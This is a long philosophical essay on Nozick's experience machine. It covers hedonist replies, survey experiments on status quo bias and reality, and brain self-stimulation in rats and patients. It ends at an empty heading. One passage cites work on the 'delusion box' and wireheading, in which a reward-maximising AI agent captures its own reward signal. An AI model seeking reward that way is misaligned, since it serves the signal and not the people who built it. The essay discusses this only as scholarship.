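Hedonism recommends the machine only if you would be there to enjoy it. Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide", and if that were literally true, a hedonist could refuse without abandoning hedonism. Bramble raises this possibility only to reject it, though the encyclopedia presents it as his view. He points out that somebody could plug you in while you were asleep. The machine would then not have to erase your memory of deciding to plug in, yet being plugged in still wouldn't seem best for you.

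Christopher Belshaw has another version of this worry. An ordinary person who was suddenly rushing up mountains and writing as well as Proust would find it very odd. To keep such a life convincing, the machine would have to alter the user's whole sense of who they are, and the person who enjoyed the result might be someone else. The encyclopedia's reply that the case guarantees survival doesn't help if that guarantee conflicts with another part of the offer, as Belshaw thinks it does. A better answer is to make the experiences less spectacular. The machine could start from the user's actual abilities and let them improve over twenty years, with unusually good luck and loyal friends. Such a life would need much less tampering, and hedonism would still rate it above most real ones.

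Bramble's own doubt is about love. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), he argues that friends who don't really care about you get small things wrong. They are too patient or not patient enough, and they miss chances to comfort you or make you laugh. This makes your life less pleasant, though you may not notice it for years. He thinks that even skilled actors couldn't keep up the right behaviour, and that a machine containing nobody who loves you might fail for the same reason. He says much the same about Kagan's deceived businessman, whose family could hardly fake affection for years without making his life less pleasant.

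For a hedonist, refusing is the right choice only if the pleasures missing from the machine are worth more than everything it can offer. Bramble argues that they are, because a pleasure exactly like one you have already had adds nothing in itself to your life as a whole, though it may relax you or keep you going. The pleasures of love differ from person to person and change as a relationship develops, so on his view no number of pleasant afternoons on a simulated beach could replace them. But most people would think a second perfect afternoon was worth having for itself, even if it felt exactly like the first.

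The obvious objection is that Nozick includes loving someone and being loved in return among the experiences the machine provides. Bramble accepts that if the machine could really supply this, plugging in would be best. He thinks plugging in still seems wrong only because we have no clear idea how a machine could do this, so our intuitions about the case are worth very little. He offers another machine that he finds easier to grasp, which calculates exactly how the universe would have gone if you had stayed outside, then gives you every experience you would have had. Bramble feels plugging into this one would make you no worse off, though he accepts not everyone will agree.

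This machine is probably no easier to imagine, since a device that can work out the future of the universe is at least as far from anything we have experienced as one that can simulate a good friend. Bramble also notes that many people would happily enter a machine with their friends. He takes this to suggest that losing other people is bad for us because of its effect on our experiences. But someone who thinks real friendship is good for us whatever it feels like would also expect people to be willing to enter with their friends.

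### Changing what counts as pleasure

A hedonist can also change the theory so that it no longer favours the machine. Wendy Donner holds that an experience is partly defined by its cause. On her view, the pleasure of real success and the machine's copy are different experiences even if nobody could tell them apart, so the real one can be better. Silverstein replies that this avoids Nozick's objection only by giving up what made hedonism distinctive. He suggests letting Donner keep the word "experience" and restating hedonism as a view about how things feel.

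Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism holds that a pleasure is worth more if it is taken in something true. In *Pleasure and the good life* (2004), he bases hedonism on pleasure as an attitude rather than on pleasant sensations. To take pleasure in your daughter's success is to be pleased about it, whatever sensations you have. He argues that the theories he builds on this basis, including the truth-adjusted one, all count as hedonism.

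An attitude can still be a state of mind, so hedonism can treat pleasure as an attitude and remain a mental state theory. It stops being one when it adjusts the value of pleasure for truth. Suppose a man takes great pleasure in the thought that his brother is alive, and the brother then dies in a distant country. The news never reaches the man, so his pleasure continues unchanged. On Feldman's adjusted theory, the pleasure is now worth less to him, so the death has made his life worse without making any difference to his mind.

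Whether the theory counts as hedonism depends partly on how the word is defined. The theory is hedonist in holding that nothing is good for anyone unless it involves pleasure. But if hedonism means that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse, the brother's death is a counterexample. Bramble's definition leads to the same verdict, since it requires that two people who have felt the same pleasures and pains be equally well off. His own theory about variety meets this requirement, because how varied your pleasures are depends only on what you have felt.

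Bramble insists on this point because he thinks the best argument for hedonism is the experience requirement, the principle that nothing can benefit or harm you unless it affects how your experiences feel. Moore (2026) examined recent arguments of this kind in a conference talk. Bramble supports the principle with the example of Vincent van Gogh, who became hugely famous after his death. If fame could benefit a person without affecting their experiences, he argues, it could benefit them when they were dead. But van Gogh's later fame doesn't seem to have made his life a fortunate one.

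This argument is less damaging to Feldman's view than it looks. A pleasure has to occur before its truth can add to its value, and the dead feel no pleasure. Feldman can therefore hold that fame van Gogh never enjoyed did nothing for him, and also that a living person can lose something without noticing. Bramble would ask why an unnoticed loss should count at all. Feldman would have to answer that being pleased about something real is better for a person than being pleased about an illusion, which is very close to what Nozick believed.

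### How many would plug in?

Silverstein, Crisp, Hewitt, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer all try to explain the intuition away. Belshaw, Bramble and Feldman do not dispute the intuition but question whether hedonism conflicts with it. Belshaw raises a worry about identity, Bramble raises one about love, and Feldman makes an adjustment for truth.

Far fewer of these writers defend plugging in. Silverstein does so most openly, saying that our lives would be better for us in the machine. He also thinks it is good that we want to stay connected to reality, because that desire serves us well in the actual world. Hewitt finds plugging in reasonable in a world with nothing important left to do, and Bramble would approve of it if the machine could really supply the pleasures of love.

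Explaining the intuition away also does less for hedonism than defending the machine would, because it only removes an objection. A hedonist still needs a separate argument, such as the experience requirement, to show that nothing except pleasure is good for us.

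## Surveys of who would plug in, stay in or leave

Nozick trusted his own reaction to the machine and expected his readers to share it. Since 2010, several researchers have put the choice to groups of students, online workers and philosophers. Most of these researchers wanted to know whether people refuse the machine because they care about reality or because they prefer to keep the life they already have. Stevenson reports that hedonists now cite the results to argue that there is no widespread intuition against hedonism.

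### Status quo bias and the reversal test

Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for keeping things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire and received either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate. They could then swap by raising a card. The gifts were assigned at random, so about half of the students should have received the one they liked less, but about 90% kept what they had.

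These students may have grown fond of their mugs, which would not be irrational. In a survey of electricity customers in California, one group was used to a reliable supply and the other to a cheaper one with more interruptions. When both groups were offered six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of the first group and 58% of the second chose the one they already had. Only about 6% of each group chose what the other group had. Bostrom and Ord think fondness is a less likely explanation here, since people are unlikely to grow fond of power cuts.

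A likely cause is loss aversion, the tendency to care more about losing something than about gaining something equally good. According to *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013), people give a possible gain only about half the weight of an equal loss. Suppose your real life contains 100 units of pleasure and life in the machine would contain 150. If you think of plugging in as losing the first life and gaining the second, the 150 units feel like 75, and you will refuse even if you care only about pleasure.

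Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way of detecting status quo bias. If someone thinks that raising human intelligence would be bad overall, we can ask them whether lowering it would be good. Most people will say that this would be bad too, which commits them to the odd view that intelligence is now at about the best level, where a small change in either direction would make things worse. If they can't explain why, we have some reason to suspect status quo bias. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they overlooked one way of answering it.

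The test only works for a quantity that can go up or down. Applied to contact with reality, it doesn't count against people who refuse the machine. They think less contact would be bad, but many would welcome more, such as finding out that a friend has been lying to them.

The EA Forum reference page *Reversal test* distinguishes the reversal that matters in this debate, which keeps the same two options but swaps which one you already have. Adam Kolber proposed it in 1994, when he asked whether you would get off an experience machine you were already connected to. Anyone who refuses to enter the machine because reality matters should also want to leave it. Someone who would neither enter nor leave seems to prefer whatever they already have.

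The psychologist Joshua Greene had the same idea independently in 2001. In his version, a woman in a white coat tells you that the life you know is a programme you selected forty years ago, and that your friends and projects will still be there if you continue. Kolber and Greene both guessed that most people would stay where they were in either case.

### Learning that you are already inside

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked undergraduates about a reversed experience machine. Ross (2022) quotes the wording in *A Response to The Experience Machine*. A stranger named Mr. Smith comes to your door and says that someone has plugged your brain into an experience machine by mistake. He says that everything you have experienced so far comes from a program designed to give you pleasure, and that even the unpleasant parts, such as queuing for concert tickets,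 were there to prepare you for something better. You can stay connected and forget the conversation, or go back to your real life.

De Brigard asked students whether they would leave the machine, using three versions of the scenario with 24 students for each. When the scenario did not describe their real life, 54% chose to leave. When they were told they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, 13% did, and when they were told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50% did. These percentages come from The Chronicle of Higher Education.

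Some summaries give only the result from the prison scenario. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, reports that the share choosing reality fell to 13% once people imagined already being in the machine, but doesn't mention prison. This makes the effect of the reversal look far larger than it was. Even a person with no status quo bias might well prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell, and Nozick had excluded comparisons with a terrible life.

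The version that gives no information about real life is the fairest comparison with Nozick's offer. De Brigard didn't survey anyone about the original machine, but Weijers (2013) did in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, and 84% of his respondents chose reality. So reversing the choice seems to have reduced support for reality by about 30 points, rather than the 71 points calculated from the prison version. This estimate is rough because the two researchers surveyed different students in different countries.

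De Brigard was struck that a luxurious real life didn't attract people more than an unknown one. He concluded that people are averse to leaving the life they have been experiencing, whether it is virtual or real. But with 24 students per version, the difference between 54% and 50% is a single student. Each percentage has a margin of error of about 20 points, so Monaco could be much more attractive than the survey suggests. The prison result is more reliable, since a difference between 13 students and 3 is unlikely to be due to chance. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) say in their review of the field, *Experimental Philosophy*, that some early studies fell short of today's standards for sample size and statistical reporting.

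Students who knew nothing about their real life may also have assumed it was much like their present one, so leaving would change little. In a second experiment, De Brigard added a warning that life outside is "not at all like the life you have experienced so far". This time 59% chose to stay and 41% to leave.

These figures suggest that a preference for the status quo explains some, but not all, refusals of Nozick's machine. If everyone either always chooses reality, always chooses the machine, or keeps whatever they have, then the 16% of Weijers's respondents who entered Nozick's machine always choose the machine, and the 54% of De Brigard's students who left when they had no information always choose reality. That leaves 30% who keep what they have. With the second experiment's figure, 41% always choose reality and 43% keep what they have. These estimates are rough because they treat two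 groups of students as one. But if dislike of change fully explained why people refuse Nozick's machine, hardly anyone would have left De Brigard's.

The wording may also have influenced people's answers. A man called Smith in sunglasses will remind many readers of the film *The Matrix*, in which machines have enslaved humanity. According to the encyclopedia, the film adds reactions that the thought experiment was not meant to produce, such as a wish not to be exploited. Some students may have chosen to leave for that reason, although De Brigard's Mr. Smith is polite and apologises.

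### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers wanted a version of the machine that favoured neither staying nor leaving. In August 2012 he surveyed four classes of first-year students, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student answered only one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 text, 66 said they would not plug in.

Weijers also asked for reasons, and about 34% of those who refused showed what he calls imaginative resistance. This happens when people reject an assumption of a thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine will break down when they've been told it works perfectly. Rawlette had suspected that such worries persist even when people are asked to set them aside, and these answers suggest that for many people they do. De Brigard's students had raised similar doubts. One argued that the machine couldn't please someone who enjoys surprises, because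 a person who has chosen every experience in advance will never be surprised.

Weijers attributed another 10% of the refusals to overactive imagination, meaning that people added things the story didn't contain. This category is less convincing because it includes people who said the machine seemed scary or unnatural, and according to the encyclopedia, the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out.

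Together the two groups make up about 29 of the 66 refusals. Without them, 37 people refuse and 13 plug in, so 74% still choose reality. The majority would disappear only if nearly all of the 29 would have plugged in once they had accepted the story. That seems unlikely, though some of the other 37 may have had similar worries that they didn't write down. Weijers accepts that people's stated reasons may not be their actual reasons.

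His final scenario is about a stranger called Boris, who has just discovered that he has spent half his life in an experience machine, switching between it and reality without noticing. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must choose one of them for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. Readers are to imagine that they have tried a machine themselves, found life in it "vastly more enjoyable and varied", and remember seeming to make decisions and face grief and difficulty there. They must ignore the effects on family, friends and society, and say which choice is best for Boris himself.

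This time 54.5% chose the machine. Rowland gives the number of respondents as 82, but no whole number out of 82 comes to 54.5%. Weijers's notes mention 77 respondents to this scenario, and 42 out of 77 is 54.5%. With either number, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the true figure for students like these could be from about 43% to 66%. If opinion were evenly divided, a sample of 77 would still produce 42 or more votes for the machine about a quarter of the time. The survey therefore shows that opinion on Boris is divided, but not that a majority favours the machine.

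An earlier run in 2011 comes closer to showing a majority. Of 124 students, 75 (60%, with a margin of error of about 9 points) chose the machine for Boris. But in that version the machine's users really did make their own decisions, while in the later one they only felt as if they did. Nozick's first complaint about the machine was that its users don't do anything, so the 2011 version removed part of what he objected to.

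In slides for a talk, Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, divides the rise from Nozick's text to the Boris case into three steps:

1. Rewriting the offer to remove irrelevant factors, while still asking people about their own lives, added 16 points to the share choosing the machine.
2. Asking about a stranger instead added 12.
3. Giving the stranger a past divided between the machine and reality added another 12.

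This comes to 40 points, slightly more than the 38 between the two end results. The largest step seems to reflect people's doubts about Nozick's machine in particular, which they lose when they read that they have tried one and enjoyed it. This step has little to do with the status quo.

It is harder to say what the second step removes. Having no stake in keeping a stranger's life the same may help people think more clearly about it, but it may also lead them to overlook what is valuable in it. For example, I might advise a stranger to take a well-paid job abroad that I would refuse because I would miss my friends, and my refusal needn't be irrational.

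Only the third step directly tests the effect of the status quo, and it changes two things at once. Readers learn that Boris has no single status quo and that nearly all his best experiences have been in the machine. The second fact gives them a reason to expect his real life to be poor, which may account for some of the 12 points. In the 2011 run, with 124 people answering one version and 93 the other, the difference was again 12 points. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, even on a test that counted only differences in the expected direction. In his slides, Weijers puts the effect of the status quo at about 25 points, with question marks on both sides of the number.

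### Keeping people or keeping things the same

Basil Smith (2011) argued that De Brigard had misread his results. People who leave De Brigard's machine lose every friend and relative they have ever known, and people who enter Nozick's machine also leave their friends and relatives behind. A person who loves their family therefore has a reason to refuse both offers, which is not a bias. Smith compared two kinds of reversed machine. In one, people who returned to reality had to begin again with new relationships. In the other, everything in reality, including the people, was the same as before. Weijers points out that the second version has the freebie problem, because people give up nothing by choosing reality.

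Smith surveyed people from two countries, a more varied group than De Brigard's students. When the story emphasised that they would have to start again if they left, 71% stayed in the machine, compared with 59% in De Brigard's similar version. Weijers thinks the extra emphasis may explain most of the difference. If so, the result supports Smith, because more people stay when they think more about what they would lose.

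Weijers's first attempt at a reversal has the fault that Smith identified. In his "Trip to Reality", you are at a conference when somebody tells you that you are in an experience machine and offers you a pill to leave it. Reality turns out to be similar but a little duller. Most of your friends and family are in other machines or don't exist, and after a few conversations you realise that your father there is not the man you know as Dad. Weijers says that far more people choose the machine in this story than in Nozick's, but he gives no figures.

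He accepts that going back for these relationships may be rational, but argues that this helps hedonists, because it means that the life we experience can be worth more than a real one. That conclusion is hasty, because someone who goes back for Dad is attached to a particular person, whether or not he is simulated. Hedonism values that attachment, like reality, only for the pleasure it brings.

In 2018 Weijers tested the importance of relationships directly. He asked 140 Americans, recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk, to imagine that it was 2062 and they had been offered a permanent place in an experience machine. Life inside would be vastly more enjoyable, without illness or disability. They would meet no real people, but would experience "enhanced versions" of their favourite ones. When asked what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should accept. A second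 group of 101 read the same text, with the addition that all their family and friends had already accepted places in their own machines and would be out of contact whether or not the participants accepted. In this group, 68% said they should accept.

The difference of 26 points has a margin of about 12, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Unlike the Boris survey, the second result shows a clear majority for the machine, at 68% with a margin of 9 points. The people who changed their answer can't simply have been avoiding change, because the machine was just as big a change in both versions and only how much reality still had to offer differed.

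This supports Smith, but it is weaker evidence on whether hedonism is true. In the second version, people who stay out lose all their friends and relatives and would probably be lonely, so a hedonist would also expect more people to enter. Those who enter don't get their real friends back either, only the experience of being with them. The addition may also have made the machine seem safe and pleasant, since everyone you trust has entered it. A version in which everyone you know has died in an accident would remove that reassurance.

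Weijers says that losing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, since the share staying out of the machine fell from 58% to 32%. But these percentages count people, and are weak evidence of how much any of them values reality. About a third of the respondents would still give up a vastly more enjoyable life to remain in a world without anybody they knew. In a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) argued that continuing relationships matter more to people than either reality or familiar surroundings. He asked his audience to imagine that all other humans are gone, and to choose between staying in a real and familiar place and entering a machine that simulates the people they knew. He predicted that most people would enter, but had not yet surveyed anyone about it.

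In the 2018 survey, people with more interest in virtual reality were more willing to plug in. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of interest reduced the odds of staying out by a little over a third. People who had felt depressed during the previous week were also more willing to plug in, though a depressed person may be making something close to the comparison that Nozick excluded. Weijers says he was "fishing" among many variables and had not corrected for it, so some of these links may be due to chance.

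### Pills and pure pleasure

In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with an "experience pill" that gives people pleasant experiences, to make the offer less artificial and disruptive than a lifetime in a tank. They found that 29% of respondents would use the machine and 53% would take the pill.

The pill changes how people feel about the world without replacing the world, so those who take it keep their real friends and go on doing real things. The encyclopedia entry compares it to amphetamines or cocaine, and treats it as a different thought experiment, in which people choose between pleasure and having feelings that suit their situation. The rise from 29% to 53% is what we would expect if many people care about reality. But the pill also replaces the machine's technology, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from that and how much from keeping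 contact with reality.

Hindriks and Douven also asked people whether they would take a pill that improves their general functioning, and 89% said yes. This is a problem for the view that people refuse the machine mainly because they dislike change, since such a pill could also change their lives a great deal. People seem more willing to give up the status quo for some things than for pleasant experiences.

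Kelly Inglis (2021) asked people about a machine that provides only pleasure. Her "universal pure pleasure machine" has no simulated world, and all of humanity is plugged into it. Only 5.3% of respondents thought this would be a good future to achieve, whereas about three times that share were willing to plug into Nozick's original machine. Inglis concluded that hedonism is false. But she asked what future humanity should aim for, which brings in moral views and ideas about the end of civilisation as well as well-being. A defender of mental state theories could also accept the result. Kraut, for instance, would expect a life of undifferentiated pleasure to be a poor one because it is so narrow.

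### Whether philosophers answer differently

Some philosophers have replied that these findings matter little, because ordinary people are not trained to keep to the terms of a thought experiment. Guido Löhr tested this defence by giving several versions of the machine to philosophers and non-philosophers. According to the encyclopedia, the philosophers also answered inconsistently across versions, and were only slightly more consistent than the non-philosophers. Löhr judged that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had failed to imagine the case as described, compared with 39% of the non-philosophers.

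Löhr's examples of such failures include "I cannot ignore my husband and son" and a remark that a girlfriend would be sad. These people may have understood the story. They gave reasons for staying that were not about their own well-being, so their answers, like Hawkins's concern for the people she loves, are no evidence against hedonism about well-being. But their mistake differs from that of someone who can't believe the machine will work, and Löhr's percentages combine the two.

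The 2020 PhilPapers Survey gives the best idea of what professional philosophers think. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked academic philosophers whether they would enter the experience machine. About 77% answered or leaned toward no, and about 13% answered or leaned toward yes. This is close to the result Weijers got from first-year students with Nozick's text, but it isn't independent confirmation, because philosophy textbooks have long presented the machine as a refutation of hedonism and philosophers who learned this as students may be repeating it. The survey question also leaves out every correction that Weijers and Rowland made to the original story.

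### What reality is worth

Rowland thinks these surveys have mostly tested the wrong thing. In the Boris case, life in the machine is far more pleasant than real life. People might choose the machine because they think only pleasure counts, but they might also think that reality is good for Boris and that the extra pleasure outweighs it, a view Rowland calls "pleasure-weighted non-hedonism". This view fits De Brigard's results, in which 87% stayed in the machine when real life was miserable but only 50% when it was luxurious.

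To separate the two views, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris will be equally happy and live equally long whether he chooses the machine or real life. He has had half of his best experiences in each, and the machine is safe. He will die if he chooses neither. Rowland recruited 81 people through Mechanical Turk, and 73 said that Boris should choose real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

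The form had no box for indifference, which is the answer hedonism implies. According to the encyclopedia, this omission severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 wrote that the choice didn't matter, and that most explained that reality matters in itself. He also expects indifferent people to tick the two boxes about equally often. If he is right, the eight votes for the machine suggest that at most about sixteen people were indifferent and about 65 of the 81 really preferred reality.

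Because of the freebie problem, indifferent people might not tick at random, but the written explanations make it hard to believe that many of the 73 were indifferent. Rowland's result is therefore good evidence that most people give reality some weight, though it can't show how much.

The surveys in which choosing reality meant giving something up are more informative about that. Their main results are listed below, ordered by the share of respondents who chose reality.

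| Survey | The choice | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 90% |
| Weijers | Nozick's 1974 machine | 84% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Short version of Nozick's machine | 71% |
| Weijers | Far more enjoyable machine, family still outside | 58% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, nothing known about real life | 54% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life in Monaco | 50% |
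| Weijers | Boris, far happier in the machine | 45% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life very different | 41% |
| Weijers | Far more enjoyable machine, family all in their own | 32% |
| Smith | Already inside, must start again outside | 29% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life in prison | 13% |

In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard again argues that status quo bias and risk aversion could explain why people refuse Nozick's machine. He adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning and fulfilment there. But his title is stronger than his surveys can support. Even when students already thought of the machine as home and knew that everything outside would be different, about four in ten chose to leave. Users of Second Life also know that they are in a virtual world and mostly meet other real people in it. Their contentment is therefore better evidence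 about Nozick's shared machine than about the solitary one.

Comparing Rowland's version of Boris with Weijers's gives a rough idea of how people weigh reality against pleasure. When the two lives were equally happy, 90% chose the real one, and when the machine was far more pleasant, 45% did. The respondents were different people, and Rowland's wording was also more reassuring about the machine in other ways. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, nearly half of them would choose reality for Boris when the two lives are equally happy and give it up for enough pleasure. Some of these people may care a lot about reality, and others may use it only to break a tie. The 45% who chose the much less enjoyable real life must be giving reality considerable weight, unless they doubted the story. For many people, then, reality matters, but enough pleasure, or the company of people they love, can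 outweigh it.

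## People and animals with direct access to reward

Survey participants only imagine the machine, and their choice has no consequences for them. But some laboratory animals and a few hospital patients have had an electrode in the brain and a switch to turn it on. The switch gave them direct access to a brain mechanism that makes a creature repeat what it has just done. It didn't give them a simulated world, so their situation is closer to Ring and Orseau's delusion box than to Nozick's tank.

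### Rats at the pedal

The psychologist James Olds discovered by accident that a rat would seek out electrical stimulation of its brain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he was using a hand-held button to send quarter-second bursts of current into the brain of a freely moving rat when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had last received one. He and his colleague Peter Milner then tried a box in which the rat could switch on the current itself by pressing a bar, and published the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954). In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2013) calls the delusion box a precise analogy to this experiment, as long as the agent using the box seeks to maximize reward.

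Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reviewed the work that followed. A rat in his box stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour even when the pedal did nothing, because it had to stand there to look out of the only opening. After that, it pressed five times an hour or less. When the pedal switched on current at a rewarding site, the rate rose to at least 200 an hour, and at the most effective sites to as many as 7,000, or nearly two presses a second. Of 76 electrodes in a rough random sample of places in the midbrain and forebrain, 36 made rats seek more stimulation, 11 made them avoid it, and 29 had no clear effect.

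Olds used a maze to test whether a rat that presses a pedal twice a second is trying to get the current, or whether each burst simply triggers the next press, as scratching an itch can make you scratch again. He put the pedal at the far end, so a rat on its first run of the day had not yet had any current that could trigger its behavior. The rats took more than 100 seconds on average to complete this run on the first day, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. They had evidently learned where the current was and were going there to get it.

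To measure how much pain rats would accept for stimulation, Olds gave them three bursts of current to the brain at one lever, then made them cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. He increased the shock to their feet until they stopped crossing. Well-fed rats withstood far more painful shocks for the current than rats deprived of food for 24 hours did for a meal, and Olds estimated that in some cases the drive for stimulation was at least twice as strong as a day's hunger. One rat pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Olds had written in 1956 that hungry rats often ignored available food to stimulate themselves.

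Not every rewarding site had this effect. One rat with an electrode further forward, in the septal area, pressed the pedal about 1,000 times whether it had access for one hour a day or for 24. Olds thought that rats with septal electrodes stopped because they had had enough, whereas rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing for as long as they physically could.

The current also seemed to act on systems that normally direct an animal towards food or a mate. At some sites, rats pressed more when they were hungry. One castrated rat responded well to a weak current when its testosterone was high, but ignored a current more than three times as strong when its testosterone was low.

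### Patients with a switch

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, put electrodes into the brains of psychiatric patients and gave some of them a button that delivered the current. The best known, whom he called B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy who had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) describe trying to change his sexual orientation with the stimulation. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, he pressed the button about 1,500 times in one three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. Moan and Heath report, based on what he told them and how he behaved, that the stimulation brought him pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation.

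Other patients had more mixed experiences. The physiologist José Delgado, in *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, describes a man with narcolepsy who had a small stimulator for seventeen weeks. A counter recorded how often he used each of several electrodes. His favourite made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached it and often felt impatient and anxious. This electrode also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a medical reason to use it even when it felt unpleasant. Heath (1963), in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, concluded from two patients that people will stimulate some parts of the brain at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

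The most detailed case is a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. Portenoy et al. (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, report that she found the current also produced erotic sensations. According to their description, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at the worst times she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and personal hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She continued even though the maximum current caused episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. Over two years she became anxious and almost completely inactive.

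Sometimes she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. How often she turned the dial suggests that she valued the current above everything else, but her requests for help suggest that she wanted to be rid of it, so it is hard to say which choice expressed what she valued.

Mind Hacks also mentions a 2005 report of a man with Parkinson's disease who found that switching his implant on and off gave him a "morphine like" sensation, which he came to enjoy. We can't judge from such reports how common this behaviour is, because doctors are more likely to write up a patient who can't leave the switch alone than one who uses it as instructed. All these people were also ill before they had a switch, so they may have pressed it partly to escape pain, sleepiness or despair. What Heath's patients said is harder still to interpret, because the man asking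 them how the current felt was also in charge of their treatment.

### Wanting without liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge has spent much of his career arguing that an animal can work this hard for something without enjoying it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) distinguishes "wanting", the motivation triggered by a reward or a reminder of it, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. The two usually occur together, but wanting depends on the brain chemical dopamine, while liking largely doesn't.

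Part of the evidence comes from rats' facial reactions to taste. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do, so researchers can measure how much a rat likes a taste without making it work for anything. When Berridge and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains, the rats never ate or drank on their own, but they licked their lips as much as ever when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. When the researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats worked harder for food and ate more of it, but showed no sign of liking it better.

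In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein reported on rats with electrodes in a region of the hypothalamus where rats readily stimulate themselves. With the current on, the rats ate at least four times as much as usual, but their faces showed no extra pleasure in sweet tastes and, if anything, more disgust. This rules out the theory that they ate more because the current made food taste better, though they may still have felt some inner pleasure unrelated to food.

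People can also work for something without noticing any pleasure from it. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an injection. On one day, one button gave a very low dose of cocaine and the other gave salt water. The users said both were worthless and often insisted they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users in a similar study worked for a dose of morphine that they said had no effect on them, though they would not work for a placebo.

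Berridge has reexamined the human electrode cases with this distinction in mind. He points out that Heath described B-19 as feeling pleasure but never quoted him saying that the current felt good. The current made B-19 want to press the button again, and it increased his desire for sex rather than replacing it. The woman with the thalamic electrode felt strongly aroused without reaching orgasm, and in the clinic she described anxiety and extreme thirst along with the erotic sensations. On Berridge's interpretation, both patients may have had a strong urge and little pleasure.

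More recent patients make this easier to believe. In 2008, Schlaepfer and colleagues described people with severe depression who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, close to where Heath had put B-19's. These patients usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. But while it was on, one man spontaneously said he wanted to see Cologne Cathedral, and a woman said she would like to take up bowling again. The man visited the cathedral the day after his operation. Drugs that act on dopamine can have similar effects. *True vignettes* (2026), a collection of cases from Parkinson's clinics, includes a woman on one of these drugs who developed a fascination with vacuum cleaners that she found bizarre. She bought one for each floor of her house, a handheld one, and another for her son. In *A qualitative study exploring the clinical phenomenology and impact of hypersexuality* (2024), a woman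 with Parkinson's who masturbated up to ten times a day said she enjoyed the release but never felt satisfied, because doing it made her want it more.

The brain's anatomy is another reason to expect electrodes to produce wanting more often than liking. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes the brain's machinery for liking as a few small "hotspots" and its machinery for wanting as large and robust. The hotspots found so far in rats are each about a cubic millimetre, so an electrode not aimed at one will probably miss them.

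Still, Berridge's case is weaker for the patients than for the rats. It relies partly on what is missing from Heath's reports, and a doctor in 1972 might not have recorded a patient's remark that the stimulation felt nice. Moan and Heath say that B-19 reported pleasure, and Portenoy and colleagues call their patient's response pleasurable. Berridge accepts that some electrodes may produce real pleasure, and that others help by relieving distress. The patients probably felt both pleasure and relief, in proportions that nobody can now determine. But the cocaine experiment shows that how often someone presses a button doesn't measure how much they enjoy the result.

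If the current mainly produced wanting rather than pleasure, the rat that went without sleep for 26 hours may not have been choosing pleasure over everything else, so its behavior is weak evidence about hedonism. The woman's decline is not evidence against hedonism either, since a hedonist would agree that someone so anxious was living badly. Even if the current had been blissful, her persistence would have shown how strongly pleasure can move a person, but not that nothing else was good for her.

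The same cases are strong evidence that a reward mechanism can be captured. The system that normally makes a rat look for food can make it keep pressing a pedal instead, even while food goes uneaten. This can happen without the rat feeling pleasure or planning anything. In Turner's terms, the current strengthened pressing the pedal because that was what the rat had just done. But an experimenter had implanted the wire, and the rat discovered what the pedal did by stepping on it. These experiments don't show that an animal would look for such a pedal if it had never felt the current.

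### Drugs that people have not tried

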